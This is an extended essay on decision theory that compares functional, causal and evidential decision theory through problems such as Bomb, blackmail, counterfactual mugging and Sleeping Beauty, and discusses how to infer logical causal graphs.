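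Yudkowsky and Soares had already accepted a verdict of this kind in a problem they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer starts a program that will publish a secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 to the agent, unless the agent pays $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay, but 0.09% of the time she wrongly predicts this of an agent that won't. A policy of paying costs $1,000 and a policy of refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900. An FDT agent therefore refuses even with the letter in its hand, knowing that the blackmailer has misjudged it and that the secret will come out. Above an error rate of 0.1%, it pays. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which it pays, presumably a slip for 0.11%.)

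A commenter on MacAskill's post pointed out that Bomb doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left, so a real agent that sees a bomb knows that the predictor made a mistake. The real agent's choice on seeing a bomb then has no influence on the prediction, so FDT recommends Right. The two sides disagree only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

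### The odds before the forecast

Abram Demski, who researches theories of this kind, argued in a reply to MacAskill's post that taking Left is optimal according to the probabilities that define the problem. He thinks a decision problem should come with a well-specified way of putting agents into it, which he calls its "construction", and that agents should be judged by how well they do under that construction. In Bomb, agents disposed to take Left nearly always keep their $100 and are unharmed. Demski compares the rare one that burns to a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds and lost.

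He therefore rejects Guaranteed Payoffs for an agent that became certain only after the forecast. But the comparison with a gambler is imperfect, because a gambler who has lost has no decision left to make, while the agent in front of the bomb can still take Right.

Demski had told MacAskill before publication that FDT should do well when judged by expected utility under the prior, meaning the probabilities an agent starts with. MacAskill replied with the example of someone who initially expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. The prior favours avocado, but she should obviously choose hummus.

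This objection fails, as Demski explained. The agent uses its prior to evaluate policies, and the best policy is to choose whichever filling it turns out to like. Following that policy gives the same result as updating on the taste. Hebbar's operator also handles the case, because how hummus tastes is not downstream of the choice and the agent has no reason to forget it. Disregarding an observation changes the decision only when the agent's output influenced what it would observe, or when the agent cares about what happens in cases its observation has ruled out.

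The reply leaves a disagreement about what a decision problem is. A second agent could find the same two boxes, but with the bomb there by accident and no prediction made. Everyone agrees that this agent should take Right. MacAskill thinks the two agents know the same relevant facts, namely that Left kills and Right costs $100. Demski thinks the first agent's problem also includes the other ways things could have gone, even though the agent knows they didn't happen.

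Later defenses of FDT have returned to Bomb, among them *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021). *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) assumes that the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision procedure, and infers that one-boxing is the right answer to Newcomb's problem. A critic can grant all of that and still take Right in Bomb, because subjunctive dependence explains why the agent's output matters to the forecast but not why the agent should ignore having seen the result. An agent with Hebbar's cut-only operator, for example, has the same graph as any other FDT agent and takes one box when box B is opaque, but it doesn't disregard having seen the bomb.

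### Three arguments for acting as though one had not looked

Yudkowsky and Soares give arguments from precommitment and from the value of information for the transparent Newcomb problem. Both are also relevant to Bomb, as is a third argument, from utility.

The argument from precommitment supports taking Left, because even a CDT agent would have committed itself to Left before the predictor ran her simulation, when the choice was between an expected loss of $10⁻¹⁸ and a loss of $100. Yudkowsky and Soares add that commitments take foresight and often money, so an agent that needs a separate commitment for each problem is at a disadvantage. They also expect a correct theory to endorse its own use, whereas a CDT agent would rewrite itself to stop following CDT in future problems. Causal decision theorists who hold that a plan can be rational to adopt but irrational to carry out think the argument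 assumes what it should prove.

The argument from the value of information applies mainly to EDT. An EDT agent in Bomb would pay almost $100 for a blindfold, provided the predictor took the blindfold into account, because it would then take Left and almost certainly survive. A blindfold wouldn't help a CDT agent in the transparent Newcomb problem, because the agent takes both boxes whether or not it can see their contents. Even where looking does harm, that doesn't show that someone who has already looked should act as if they hadn't.

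Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that the argument from utility gives the other two arguments their force. They argue that FDT agents end up richer on average, and that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT. They find it strange that the correct theory of rationality could be one that parents should protect their children from.

Schwarz asks how to measure this success. Suppose someone can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay, and the victim is certain never to be in such a situation again. If ruin costs $1,000,000 and payers always receive the threat, FDT recommends refusing whenever fewer than one refuser in a million receives it. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay, since "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that this is not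 much of an objection, because neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

Among people who are being blackmailed, those who follow CDT do far better than those who follow FDT. FDT agents do better only if one also counts how rarely anyone blackmails them. Schwarz agrees that an engineer building an agent to do well over its lifetime should count this, but he denies that it shows refusing is rational for someone who has received the threat. He prefers to test which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them, though he can't prove that his test is better either.

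MacAskill makes a related distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. In chess, checkmating the opponent's king is the criterion for winning, while rules such as not bringing the queen out early are a procedure for playing well. MacAskill reads Yudkowsky and Soares as mostly asking which procedure an agent should run, whereas CDT and EDT are criteria for judging acts. The best procedure also depends on the world, since a loving parent would hope their daughter followed a different procedure in a world that burned followers of FDT at the stake.

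Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such worlds by restricting their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent has accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. They concede that they can't yet define fairness formally. One difficulty is that someone might keep a copy of an FDT agent and punish anyone who acts as the copy does. An FDT agent always loses this game, although the punishment depends only on acts. Schwarz doubts that any definition could be neutral, because a defender of CDT will say that in Newcomb's problem the outcome also depends on what is already in the box, which the agent doesn't control.

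Schwarz also gives a case where he thinks FDT agents do not come out ahead in any sense. In Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than never have existed. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose that a happy life is worth 100 to him, a miserable one 10 and never existing 0. He is 95% sure that his father ran the same algorithm, and assumes that otherwise his father would have had him anyway. His existence is downstream of the algorithm's output, so the do-operator does not hold it fixed. FDT therefore assigns a value of 10 to having children and 0.05 × 100 = 5 to not having them. He has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent in his place has none and is happy.

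This problem has the same structure as the hitchhiker problem, with the father in place of the driver, so a defender can say that men whose algorithm outputs "don't" are mostly never born. However, that defence requires counting people who never exist among the losers, which is much harder to justify than counting hitchhikers who die in the desert.

By 2026 the two sides had moved little on this point. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog insists that decision theory is about which decisions are sensible, not about which dispositions are desirable or how one should program an AI. A commenter objected that this settles the dispute by definition. The objection is fair, but defining rationality by the average success of a type of agent also settles the dispute by definition, in favor of the other side.

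### Doubting that one is really there

Some defenders reject the premise that the agent knows whether it is real or imagined. In reply to Schwarz, the LessWrong user dxu argued that the blackmail story leaves open whether the victim is the real person or a version the blackmailer imagines while deciding whether to make the threat. Since the blackmailer rarely threatens people who refuse, a victim who is going to refuse is probably the imagined one. Schwarz responded in 2020 that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he can do would make him merely hypothetical.

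The argument is more persuasive when the predictor runs a detailed simulation, as in Bomb. An agent that sees a bomb might then be the simulated one, whose choice determines whether the real agent faces a bomb. Bentham's Bulldog replies that he knows he isn't a simulation because he is conscious, and one can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious. A commenter answered that if the agent can detect this difference and chooses differently because of it, the simulation no longer reliably predicts what the agent will do.

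That answer seems right, but it does not justify disregarding what one has seen in every case. The driver in the hitchhiker problem reads the hitchhiker's face and need not simulate anyone, so a hitchhiker who has reached town has no reason to suspect that the driver is simulating it.

The argument also assumes that the agent, if it is the simulation, cares what happens to the real agent. The commenter who found the ambiguity in Bomb thought that a selfish agent should take Right even if it has no idea whether it is real or simulated. If it is the simulation, taking Left benefits only someone else, and if it is real, taking Left kills it. The commenter considered this a problem for a theory of human choice, because human values plausibly include this kind of selfishness, but not for designing an AI, since nobody needs to make an AI selfish.

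### Commitment instead of forgetting

An agent could skip the forgetting step and pay the driver only because it had earlier committed to paying, or because it would have made that commitment, even if it never did. Hebbar calls the second approach commitment-style updatelessness.

An actual commitment need not conflict with Guaranteed Payoffs. If the hitchhiker signs a contract in the desert with a $2,000 penalty for not paying, paying $1,000 is its best option once it reaches town. Schwarz suggests that a change in preferences can have the same effect. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse a blackmailer under CDT, and blackmailers will learn to leave such people alone. Similarly, a hitchhiker that would feel more than $1,000 worth of shame at cheating its rescuer would pay her. Schwarz concedes that a CDT agent with such preferences would still take both transparent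 boxes, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

By contrast, a hitchhiker that has only resolved to pay could gain $1,000 in town by changing its mind, and Guaranteed Payoffs implies that it should. MacAskill accepts this result. His alternative to FDT, "Global CDT", uses CDT to evaluate kinds of agent as well as acts. On this view, being a person who pays can be right even though the act of paying is wrong. Like Demski, anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should keep its resolution rejects the third premise, though only for agents that have made a resolution.

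This view does badly for agents that never had the chance to commit. Suppose a hitchhiker had never thought about commitments before the driver looked at its face. If it reaches the town, it has no promise to keep, so it refuses to pay. The driver can usually tell that it would refuse, so its expected payoff before she judges it is −$990,000, compared with −$10,990 for an agent that pays without having committed. Telling it to commit earlier doesn't help. Hebbar objects that it isn't sensible to defect in the twin prisoner's dilemma merely because one failed to commit beforehand, and the same objection applies here.

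Commitments also come too late for any situation an agent is born into, as with ECL. In Bomb, this limit looks more like an advantage. If the predictor died before the agent was born, the agent could not have committed to anything before the predictor simulated it. An agent that acts only on commitments it actually made can therefore take Right without breaking any. If it instead acts on the commitments it would have made before the simulation, it takes Left and burns to death, because it would have committed to Left.

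| What the agent acts on | Hitchhiker that resolved to pay | Hitchhiker that never committed | Bomb, forecast before birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything it has seen | Refuse | Refuse | Right |
| Commitments it made | Pay | Refuse | Right |
| Commitments it would have made | Pay | Pay | Left |
| The forgetting operator | Pay | Pay | Left |

No row lists a recommendation both to pay without a commitment and to take Right. A theory could recommend both by treating a difference between the cases as decisive, such as the size of the loss or the rarity of the situation, but neither Hebbar's operator nor a commitment gives a reason to do so.

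In the 2026 discussion of Bentham's Bulldog's article, a defender of CDT asked why comparisons between the theories let an agent decide to follow FDT but don't let a CDT agent bind itself psychologically. If an agent can adopt FDT in time to affect a prediction, a CDT agent should be able to bind itself in time too. This is a good point about people, who could resolve today to keep any commitment it would have been good to have made. Few people have had their behaviour modelled so precisely that such a resolution would come too late. The resolution would work for nearly every hitchhiker, though not for someone who first hears of the idea after reaching the town.

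Such a resolution would also involve disregarding more than Hebbar's operator does, because someone who asks what they would have committed to beforehand may have to ignore facts that their output never influenced, such as how a coin landed.

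## What forgetting leaves out: coin tosses, updatelessness and copies

A coin toss is a simple case of something an agent can observe but can't influence. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) builds a decision problem around one. Omega, LessWrong's name for an honest and highly reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent first hears of the arrangement after the coin has landed tails, and it will never meet Omega again. The problem is whether the agent should pay.

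### Counterfactual mugging

Paying now gains the agent nothing. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying looked very good:

| Policy when asked | Heads (50%) | Tails (50%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Paying has the higher average payoff as long as Omega predicts correctly more than 50.5% of the time.

In a logical causal graph of the problem, arrows run from the algorithm's output to Omega's prediction and to the agent's payment. No arrow runs from the output to the coin, or to Omega's request, which Omega makes whenever the coin lands tails. An agent that uses the cut-and-forget operator therefore has nothing to forget. It keeps the observation of tails, compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses to pay. An agent that uses the forget-only operator also refuses, because the output is no evidence about the coin.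 Both agents would pay the driver in the hitchhiker problem, where being in town is downstream of the output.

The result can depend on how the agent learned about the coin. In a variant that Hebbar doesn't discuss, Omega asks for money only when it expects to get it. Both policies have the same payoffs as before, but the request now depends on the agent's output. The agent therefore forgets the request and everything it inferred from the request, including that the coin landed tails. It then expects $4,950 from paying, so it pays. If it had watched the coin land, it would have kept that observation and refused. It is hard to see why this difference should matter.

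LessWrong's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* calls CDT and EDT dynamically inconsistent here, because both refuse to pay Omega when they face the problem but would have agreed to if asked beforehand. An agent that relies on forgetting is inconsistent in the same way.

A commenter on Nesov's post defended paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads and Omega told you it would have given you $10,000, but it predicted that you would refuse to pay on tails. You would then wish you were the kind of person who pays. Another commenter replied that the two cases are no longer equally likely once the coin has landed. The dispute over Bomb is also about whether a decision problem includes outcomes that the agent knows didn't happen. Refusing is easier to sympathise with when Omega asks for more money. If it asked for $9,900 on the same terms, paying would still be worth $50 on average before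 the toss.

Someone else invented "No-mega", a predictor that gives $10,000 to agents that would have refused Omega. If an agent has probability *p* of meeting No-mega and otherwise meets Omega, paying Omega is the better policy only when *p* is below about 33%. An agent that doesn't update on the coin can't simply ignore No-mega because it has met Omega. It has to consider how likely each predictor was beforehand, and it may never have had an opinion about that.

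### Acting without updating

Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for FDT recommends paying because it leaves observations out of the agent's model. The coin therefore keeps its 50% chance of heads, and paying has an expected value of $4,950. Hebbar's operator gives the same answer as their formula in the hitchhiker problem but a different answer in the coin problem.

Dai's updateless decision theory also recommends paying. *Towards a New Decision Theory*, where Dai published it, uses Nesov's problem as its first example. Nesov had introduced the problem five months earlier, in March 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. Dai writes the situation as a short program that starts the agent with $100. On one side of the coin, the program runs the agent's algorithm, and on the other it runs Omega's prediction of that algorithm. The agent ends with $0 or $10,100 if the algorithm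 pays, an average of $5,050, and with $100 either way if it refuses. The agent never sets the probability of either side to zero, and it can ignore a possibility only when its output makes no difference there.

An agent that doesn't update can still respond to evidence. In Dai's second example, an urn holds five red and five white balls. Someone draws them without replacement, and an AI predicts the colour of each one, aiming for the best average score over all possible orders of the balls. Suppose the first ball is red. Before the draws began, the chance of red followed by red was 1/2 × 4/9 = 2/9, and the chance of red followed by white was 1/2 × 5/9 = 5/18. What the AI predicts after seeing one red ball affects its score only in those two cases, and the best prediction for them is a 4/9 chance of red, the same prediction an agent that had updated would make.

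The two approaches differ when an output has effects in cases that the observation rules out. In the urn example, the prediction made after a red ball has no effect if the first ball was white, but in counterfactual mugging, what the agent does on tails determines what it receives on heads.

In Dai's first version, the agent chooses a single output for the input it has received, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's formula. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, meaning a mapping from inputs to outputs. Before considering its input, the agent computes the expected utility of every policy and picks the best. It then looks up the output that policy prescribes for its input.

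Choosing a policy makes no difference in counterfactual mugging, but it helps when copies of an agent have to coordinate. Suppose one copy sees the label "1" and the other sees "2", and each must press a red or a green button. Both get $10 if they press different colours. An agent that sets only its output for the label it sees must guess what it would do on seeing the other label. If each copy thinks the other will probably press green, both press red and get nothing. An agent that chooses a policy can select "red on 1, green on 2" and collect the $10. In a graph, the policy becomes the action node, with arrows to the output for each observation.

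*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* gives a general argument for selecting policies. An agent that selects a policy can always choose one that imitates conditioning on its observations, but conditioning doesn't always produce the best policy. The argument is sound if one measures success by the average outcome expected before the observation, but someone who refuses to pay Omega rejects that measure.

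### A digit of π in place of the coin

Logical counterfactual mugging replaces the coin with a logical fact. Suppose Omega asks an agent for $100 if a certain distant digit of π is odd. If the digit is even, Omega gives the agent $10,000, provided it predicted that the agent would pay in the odd case. The agent has worked out that the digit is odd.

The digit isn't downstream of the agent's output, so the forgetting step doesn't remove it and the agent refuses to pay. In *Operationalizing FDT*, Hebbar says that his version of FDT pays only if one separately adds "commitment-style logical updatelessness", meaning that the agent does what it would have committed to before it knew the logical fact. He notes that EDT and CDT need the same addition, and concedes that this may make his construction less appealing than a theory that could replace such commitments.

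Yudkowsky and Soares's formula doesn't settle the matter. If Omega announces the digit, the announcement is an observation, which the agent uses only to select an output variable. The agent pays if its probability distribution still gives the digit an even chance of being odd. But the formula takes that distribution as given and doesn't specify whether it should include the results of the agent's own calculations.

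| What the agent disregards | Hitchhiker | Coin | Digit it has calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Observations downstream of its output | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| All observations, but not calculations | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| All observations and the calculation | Pay | Pay | Pay |

The case for paying is weaker when the bet is on a digit than when it is on a coin toss. Before a coin lands, everyone who understands the bet is equally uncertain about the result. The digit was always fixed, and the agent was uncertain only because it hadn't worked it out. An agent that calculated faster would have known the digit before Omega made its offer, and would never have wanted to commit to paying.

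A comment under Dai's post suggests that an AI should output whatever its creator would have wanted for each input. Such an AI would pay in the ordinary mugging, because paying maximised the creator's expected utility when they wrote the code. If the mugging depends on the digit instead, whether the AI pays depends on whether the creator had happened to calculate that digit. An agent that wants to be updateless about logic needs a way to decide how much mathematics to unlearn.

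### Sleeping Beauty

Hebbar's second reason to stop updating on observations comes from the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, describes the standard version. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. She remembers no earlier awakening and can't tell what day it is. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to tails?

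"Halfers" answer 1/2, because she was certain to wake at least once however the coin landed. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because if the experiment is run many times, one-third of the awakenings follow heads.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) is a general principle that supports the thirders. It multiplies the prior probability of each possible world by the number of observers in that world who have exactly the agent's evidence, counting each awakening separately. Heads gets a weight of 1/2 × 1 and tails a weight of 1/2 × 2, so the odds are 2:1 in favour of tails.

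Suppose that at each awakening, Beauty can take a bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $3 on heads. A thirder who considers only the present awakening values the bet at 2/3 × $1 − 1/3 × $3, a loss of about 33 cents, and declines. But Beauty will decide the same way at both awakenings. If she counts both wins as results of her decision, she values the bet at 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3, a gain of about 33 cents, and accepts. She then loses $3 in half of all experiments and wins $2 in the other half, an average loss of 50 cents per experiment.

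The second awakening enters the calculation twice, first by raising the probability of tails and then by doubling the winnings on tails. The table gives the most Beauty will risk losing if the coin lands heads for each dollar she could win per awakening if it lands tails.

| Probability of tails | Crediting this awakening | Crediting both awakenings |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | $1 | $2 |
| 2/3 (SIA) | $2 | $4 |

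The break-even figure over many experiments is $2. Beauty can reach it by counting the extra awakening in either her probabilities or her stakes, but counting it in both gives 4:1 odds. Conitzer credits the philosopher Rachael Briggs with proving that causal thirders and evidential halfers are both safe from Dutch books in problems of this kind. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept individually but that together guarantee a loss.

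The other two combinations are not safe. Christopher Hitchcock devised a Dutch book against halfers who follow CDT. Before Beauty sleeps, she accepts a bet that wins her 15 on tails and loses her 15 on heads. At each awakening, she accepts another that wins her 10 on heads and loses her 10 on tails. She ends up losing 5 whether the coin lands heads or tails. A halfer who follows EDT declines the second bet, because she counts its loss on tails twice. The dispute continues, and *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfers partly by arguing that CDT is the wrong theory for this problem.

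The $3 bet can produce a sure loss for a Beauty who double counts. On Sunday, she is offered a bet that wins $2.50 on heads and loses $2.40 on tails, which she should accept because the coin is fair. She then accepts the $3 bet whenever she wakes. On heads she gains $2.50 and loses $3, and on tails she loses $2.40 and gains $2.

### Why FDT double counts

EDT credits a decision to both awakenings because Beauty's choice at one is evidence of her choice at the other. FDT does so more directly, since Beauty runs the same algorithm on the same input each time and her graph therefore has one output node with arrows to both acts. If an FDT agent dropped one of these arrows, it would also lose its reason to cooperate with its twin. An FDT agent that also uses SIA accepts bets at 4:1. Hebbar reaches the same conclusion, though he leaves open a remote possibility that FDT has some elegant way to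 avoid it. *Anthropics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise says that SIA exposes any theory, evidential or functional, to a Dutch book if the theory lets an agent "control" all its instances.

Sleeping Beauty's awakenings depend on the coin, not on whether she bets. Her observation that she is awake therefore doesn't depend on her output, so the operator doesn't forget it and keeps the SIA update based on it.

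Becoming a halfer doesn't fully solve the problem either. Conitzer describes a variant in which Beauty always wakes twice. One coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black, and a second decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. When she wakes in a white room, three equally likely possibilities remain, and the second coin landed "opposite" in two of them, so halfers and thirders should agree that the probability of "opposite" is 2/3.

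Before the experiment, Beauty can buy a bet that gains 22 if the second coin lands "grey" and loses 20 if it lands "opposite". Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can buy a bet that gains 9 on "opposite" and loses 24 on "grey". If she buys every bet offered, she loses 2 whatever happens.

The first bet is favourable. For the second, an EDT agent in a white room reasons that she would make the same choice in a black one, since the two situations are symmetrical. She therefore expects to gain 18 on "opposite", and the bet looks worth 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4. She accepts, which completes the Dutch book against her. Because she can see that she is in a white room, her calculation leaves out the case in which she wakes in a black room and then a grey one, where betting in the black room loses money.

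Conitzer aims his argument at EDT, but it can also apply to an FDT agent, depending on what the agent's action node controls. If seeing white and seeing black have separate output nodes, and the agent cuts any arrows from a common cause, it treats its choice as affecting only the bet in the white room. The bet is then worth 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2, and the agent declines. If one node controls its choice in both rooms, it accepts, as an EDT agent does. The argument therefore applies to an FDT agent that updates on seeing one room and then chooses a policy for both.

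### Never updating on observations

Hebbar gives FDT the patch that he thinks EDT needs, which has two parts:

1. The agent never changes its probabilities in response to observations, even its probabilities for logical facts.
2. It changes its probabilities for logical facts to some extent in response to logical arguments, though it may need to be partly updateless about these too.

The first part removes the double counting. Beauty keeps the probability of tails at 1/2, treats her decision as made at both awakenings, and bets at 2:1. In the coloured rooms, she keeps the probability of "opposite" at 1/2. Betting in both the white and the black room is then worth 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3, so she declines.

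This part of the patch freezes the agent's empirical beliefs at its prior, but the agent still acts on what it sees, as Dai's AI does with the urn. Hebbar describes this as "wagers replace updates" and expects the agent to behave mostly normally. One exception is the ordinary form of counterfactual mugging. Forgetting alone doesn't make an agent pay Omega after a coin toss, but an agent using his full version of FDT should pay, because it never updates on tails.

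Hebbar calls FDT's incompatibility with empirical updates very unfortunate and a reason to be tempted by CDT, which generally works with SIA. A commenter asked why it was unfortunate, since one could regard probabilities as a lossy abstraction and stop updating. *Anthropics* takes a similar view and recommends Stuart Armstrong's approach, which is to reason about decisions without assigning probabilities to which observer one is. Armstrong's *Anthropic Decision Theory* describes the approach as the anthropic version of updateless and functional decision theory.

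*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) opposes this trend and denies that double counting and Dutch books are decisive objections. One can question how much the sure loss proves. The loss shows that Beauty's bets on Sunday and Monday are a bad plan when taken together, but someone who thinks each choice should be judged only by her present beliefs may not mind that. Few people who hold that view would be attracted to FDT, however, since they would also refuse to pay the driver.

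### What remains to forget

A hitchhiker that never updates on observations doesn't need to forget that it is in town, so the cut-only operator recommends paying the driver, just as cut-and-forget does. The blackmailer's letter doesn't change such an agent's probability of termites either, so every operator recommends refusing to pay her. Hebbar used the hitchhiker to argue for forgetting, but the example no longer supports forgetting once he adds this patch.

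Forgetting still matters when an agent learns something by reasoning. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem has the predictor's source code and deduces, without looking in box B, that the program fills it. The patch allows the agent to accept this conclusion because it came from a logical argument. But the program's result depends on the agent's own algorithm, so the conclusion is downstream of the agent's output. An agent that keeps the conclusion will take both boxes, because the million dollars seems to be there either way, while an agent that forgets it will take only one. Hebbar similarly says in a footnote that the operator can undo logical facts downstream of an action, so the hitchhiker does not need logical updatelessness.

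This makes the forgetting step harder to carry out. Hebbar's worry about forgetting a logical fact while remembering its relations to other facts hardly mattered for the hitchhiker, but after the patch, only logical conclusions are left to forget. The patch also brings FDT closer to an EDT that never updates. The main remaining differences are whether to cut incoming arrows and how to treat logical conclusions.

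The patch needs a boundary between observations and logical arguments. An agent may accept the result of a sum it does "internally" but not one it reads from a calculator. Hebbar calls this boundary "arbitrary and ugly" and doesn't know whether a better approach exists.

A calculator's output has to count as an observation because updating on it can lead to double counting. Suppose 100 copies of an agent each check the same mathematical claim on their own calculator. They initially give the claim a 50% chance, and each calculator is right 90% of the time. An agent whose calculator shows "true" updates to odds of 9:1. If it then treats its bet as made by every copy that saw "true", it expects 90 such copies if the claim is true and 10 if it is false, so it bets at 81:1. Without the update, it bets at the correct odds of 9:1. The patch still lets agents update on their own mental arithmetic,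 though, and copies whose arithmetic goes wrong one time in ten would double count in the same way.

In logical counterfactual mugging, whether an agent pays Omega can depend on this boundary. An agent that reads the digit of π from a calculator leaves its probability at 50% and pays. An agent that works out the digit in its head accepts the result and refuses. Before learning the digit, an agent that expects to calculate it can foresee that it will refuse and that Omega will predict this, so it would pay almost $4,950 to avoid doing the calculation. Being updateless about logical arguments would remove that incentive, but the agent would then need an earlier state of ignorance from which to judge its options.

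## Where the logical causal graph comes from

Every recommendation so far has relied on a hand-drawn graph. A wrong arrow can change the recommendation, as it does for the cut-and-forget agent that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

*Operationalizing FDT* proposes a way to find the arrows in the logical causal graph. Hebbar starts from the intuition that some logical facts cause others, and that this relation, unlike correlation, has a direction. In Newcomb's problem, the fact that the agent's algorithm one-boxes causes the fact that the predictor fills the box, not the other way round. He also gives an example from pure mathematics, where a positive power of 3 and a positive power of 5 differ by 2 in only two cases (3 and 5, and 27 and 25). He regards this as the effect of another mathematical fact. It seems natural to say that there are two such pairs partly because 27 − 25 = 2, and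 strange to say the reverse.

Intuitions like these can't settle disagreements about the graph. Hebbar guesses that the concept of causality is closely tied to which variables are independent of each other, and that these independence facts are enough to define causation among logical facts too. If he is right, an agent could work out the graph's arrows from its own probabilities, without intervening on anything.

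### Chains, common causes and common effects

Two variables are independent if learning one doesn't change the probabilities of the other, so that P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). Hebbar calls variables that are not independent "related". In *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, Janzing and Schölkopf (2008) connect independence with graphs through what they call the causal Markov condition, the principle that once one knows all the direct causes of a variable, its non-effects give no further information about it.

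The sprinkler example contains the three patterns that matter:

- **Common cause:** The season influences both the rain and the sprinkler. The chance of rain is 50% when the sprinkler is off and 20% when it is on, so the two are related. Within the dry season, the chance of rain is 10% either way.
- **Chain:** Rain wets the pavement, which makes it slippery. Rain is related to slipperiness, but someone who already knows whether the pavement is wet learns nothing more about slipperiness from hearing that it rained.
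- **Common effect:** Within the dry season, rain and the sprinkler are independent, but either one wets the pavement. If the pavement is wet, the chance of rain is 10% when the sprinkler is on and 100% when it is off.

| Graph | A and C | A and C, given B |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: A → B → C | Related | Independent |
| Common cause: A ← B → C | Related | Independent |
| Common effect: A → B ← C | Independent | Related |

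A common effect leaves a pattern of its own, so the probabilities can reveal which way its arrows point. A chain and a common cause leave the same pattern as each other, and so does a chain that runs backwards from C to A. The rules of probability let one write a single distribution in all three ways:

P(a) × P(b | a) × P(c | b) = P(b) × P(a | b) × P(c | b) = P(c) × P(b | c) × P(a | b)

With only two variables, the direction is always undetermined, as with the earthquakes and recessions. Janzing and Schölkopf say that the usual methods rarely identify a unique graph and often leave a large class of graphs that entail the same independences.

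These methods also need to assume faithfulness, which favors graphs whose structure implies every observed independence. Without this assumption, one could explain any independence as two influences that happen to cancel. If the strength of each influence were drawn at random from a continuous range, an exact cancellation would have probability zero.

### A rule for ruling out causes

*A simple rule for causation* (Hebbar, 2026) gives a shortcut for inferring causal direction. If even one thing is related to A but independent of B, then A is not upstream of B. If everything related to A is also related to B, we can be moderately confident that A is upstream of B, and more confident if we have measured many things in a complicated graph.

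His example is the claim that rain causes him to carry an umbrella. Anything related to rain should also be related to carrying the umbrella. The reverse need not hold. Laziness might make him leave the umbrella at home without being related to the weather, which shows that carrying the umbrella doesn't cause rain.

To see why the rule works, suppose that A is upstream of B and that X is related to A. If X influences A, it also influences B through A. If A influences X, then A is a common cause of X and B. If something else influences both X and A, it also influences B through A. In each case X is related to B. But if B is upstream of A, then X and B can be independent causes of A, so that X is related to A but not to B.

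Hebbar derives the rule by going through the possible patterns of dependence among A, B and a third variable. A single observation can refute either "A causes B" or "B causes A", but none of these patterns can refute the hypothesis that A and B only share a common cause. The evidence that A causes B is therefore that a thorough search has found no counterexample.

Hebbar describes two exceptions. The first is a control system, such as a thermostat. A cold room tends to stay cold, but it also makes the thermostat turn up the heat. If the thermostat works perfectly, the two effects cancel, and the present temperature is independent of the later temperature but still related to the thermostat's output. The rule then wrongly implies that the thermostat has no effect on the room.

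The second exception arises when every measurable cause of A is also a cause of B. Then nothing we can measure is related to A alone, and the rule wrongly suggests that A causes B.

### Applying the rule to Newcomb's problem

Hebbar doesn't apply this rule to Newcomb's problem, so this example is new. Suppose the predictor runs a program that simulates the agent's algorithm. The program has a 2% chance of having a bug that makes it fill box B regardless, and otherwise it is always right. If the algorithm is 50% likely to one-box, the predictor is right 99% of the time.

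The box is certain to be full if the bug is present and 50% likely to be full if it isn't. But the bug is independent of what the agent's algorithm outputs. By the rule, the contents of the box are not upstream of the output.

Testing the opposite direction requires something related to the output but not to the box. Suppose the algorithm is 10% likely to one-box if it accepts the dominance argument and 90% likely otherwise. The simulation accepts the argument in the same circumstances, so the box is 11.8% likely to be full if the algorithm accepts the argument and 90.2% likely if it doesn't. Any other step in the algorithm that influences the output would also influence the simulation's output. This failure to find a counterexample is evidence that the output is upstream of the box.

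The result is different if A is the physical act. A twitch might make the agent's hand grab both boxes regardless of what its algorithm returned. The twitch is related to the act but independent of the box's contents, so the act is not upstream of those contents. The same rule therefore supports CDT's graph for the act and FDT's graph for the output.

However, the rule's result depends on how the predictor makes mistakes. Suppose she has no bug but leaves out one rarely used routine when she simulates the algorithm. The routine makes the algorithm take both boxes if two particular distant digits of π are both zero, which has a 1% chance. Those digits are related to the output and independent of the forecast. The rule then implies that the output is not upstream of the box, and that the output and the box share a cause, which is the part of the algorithm that the predictor did simulate.

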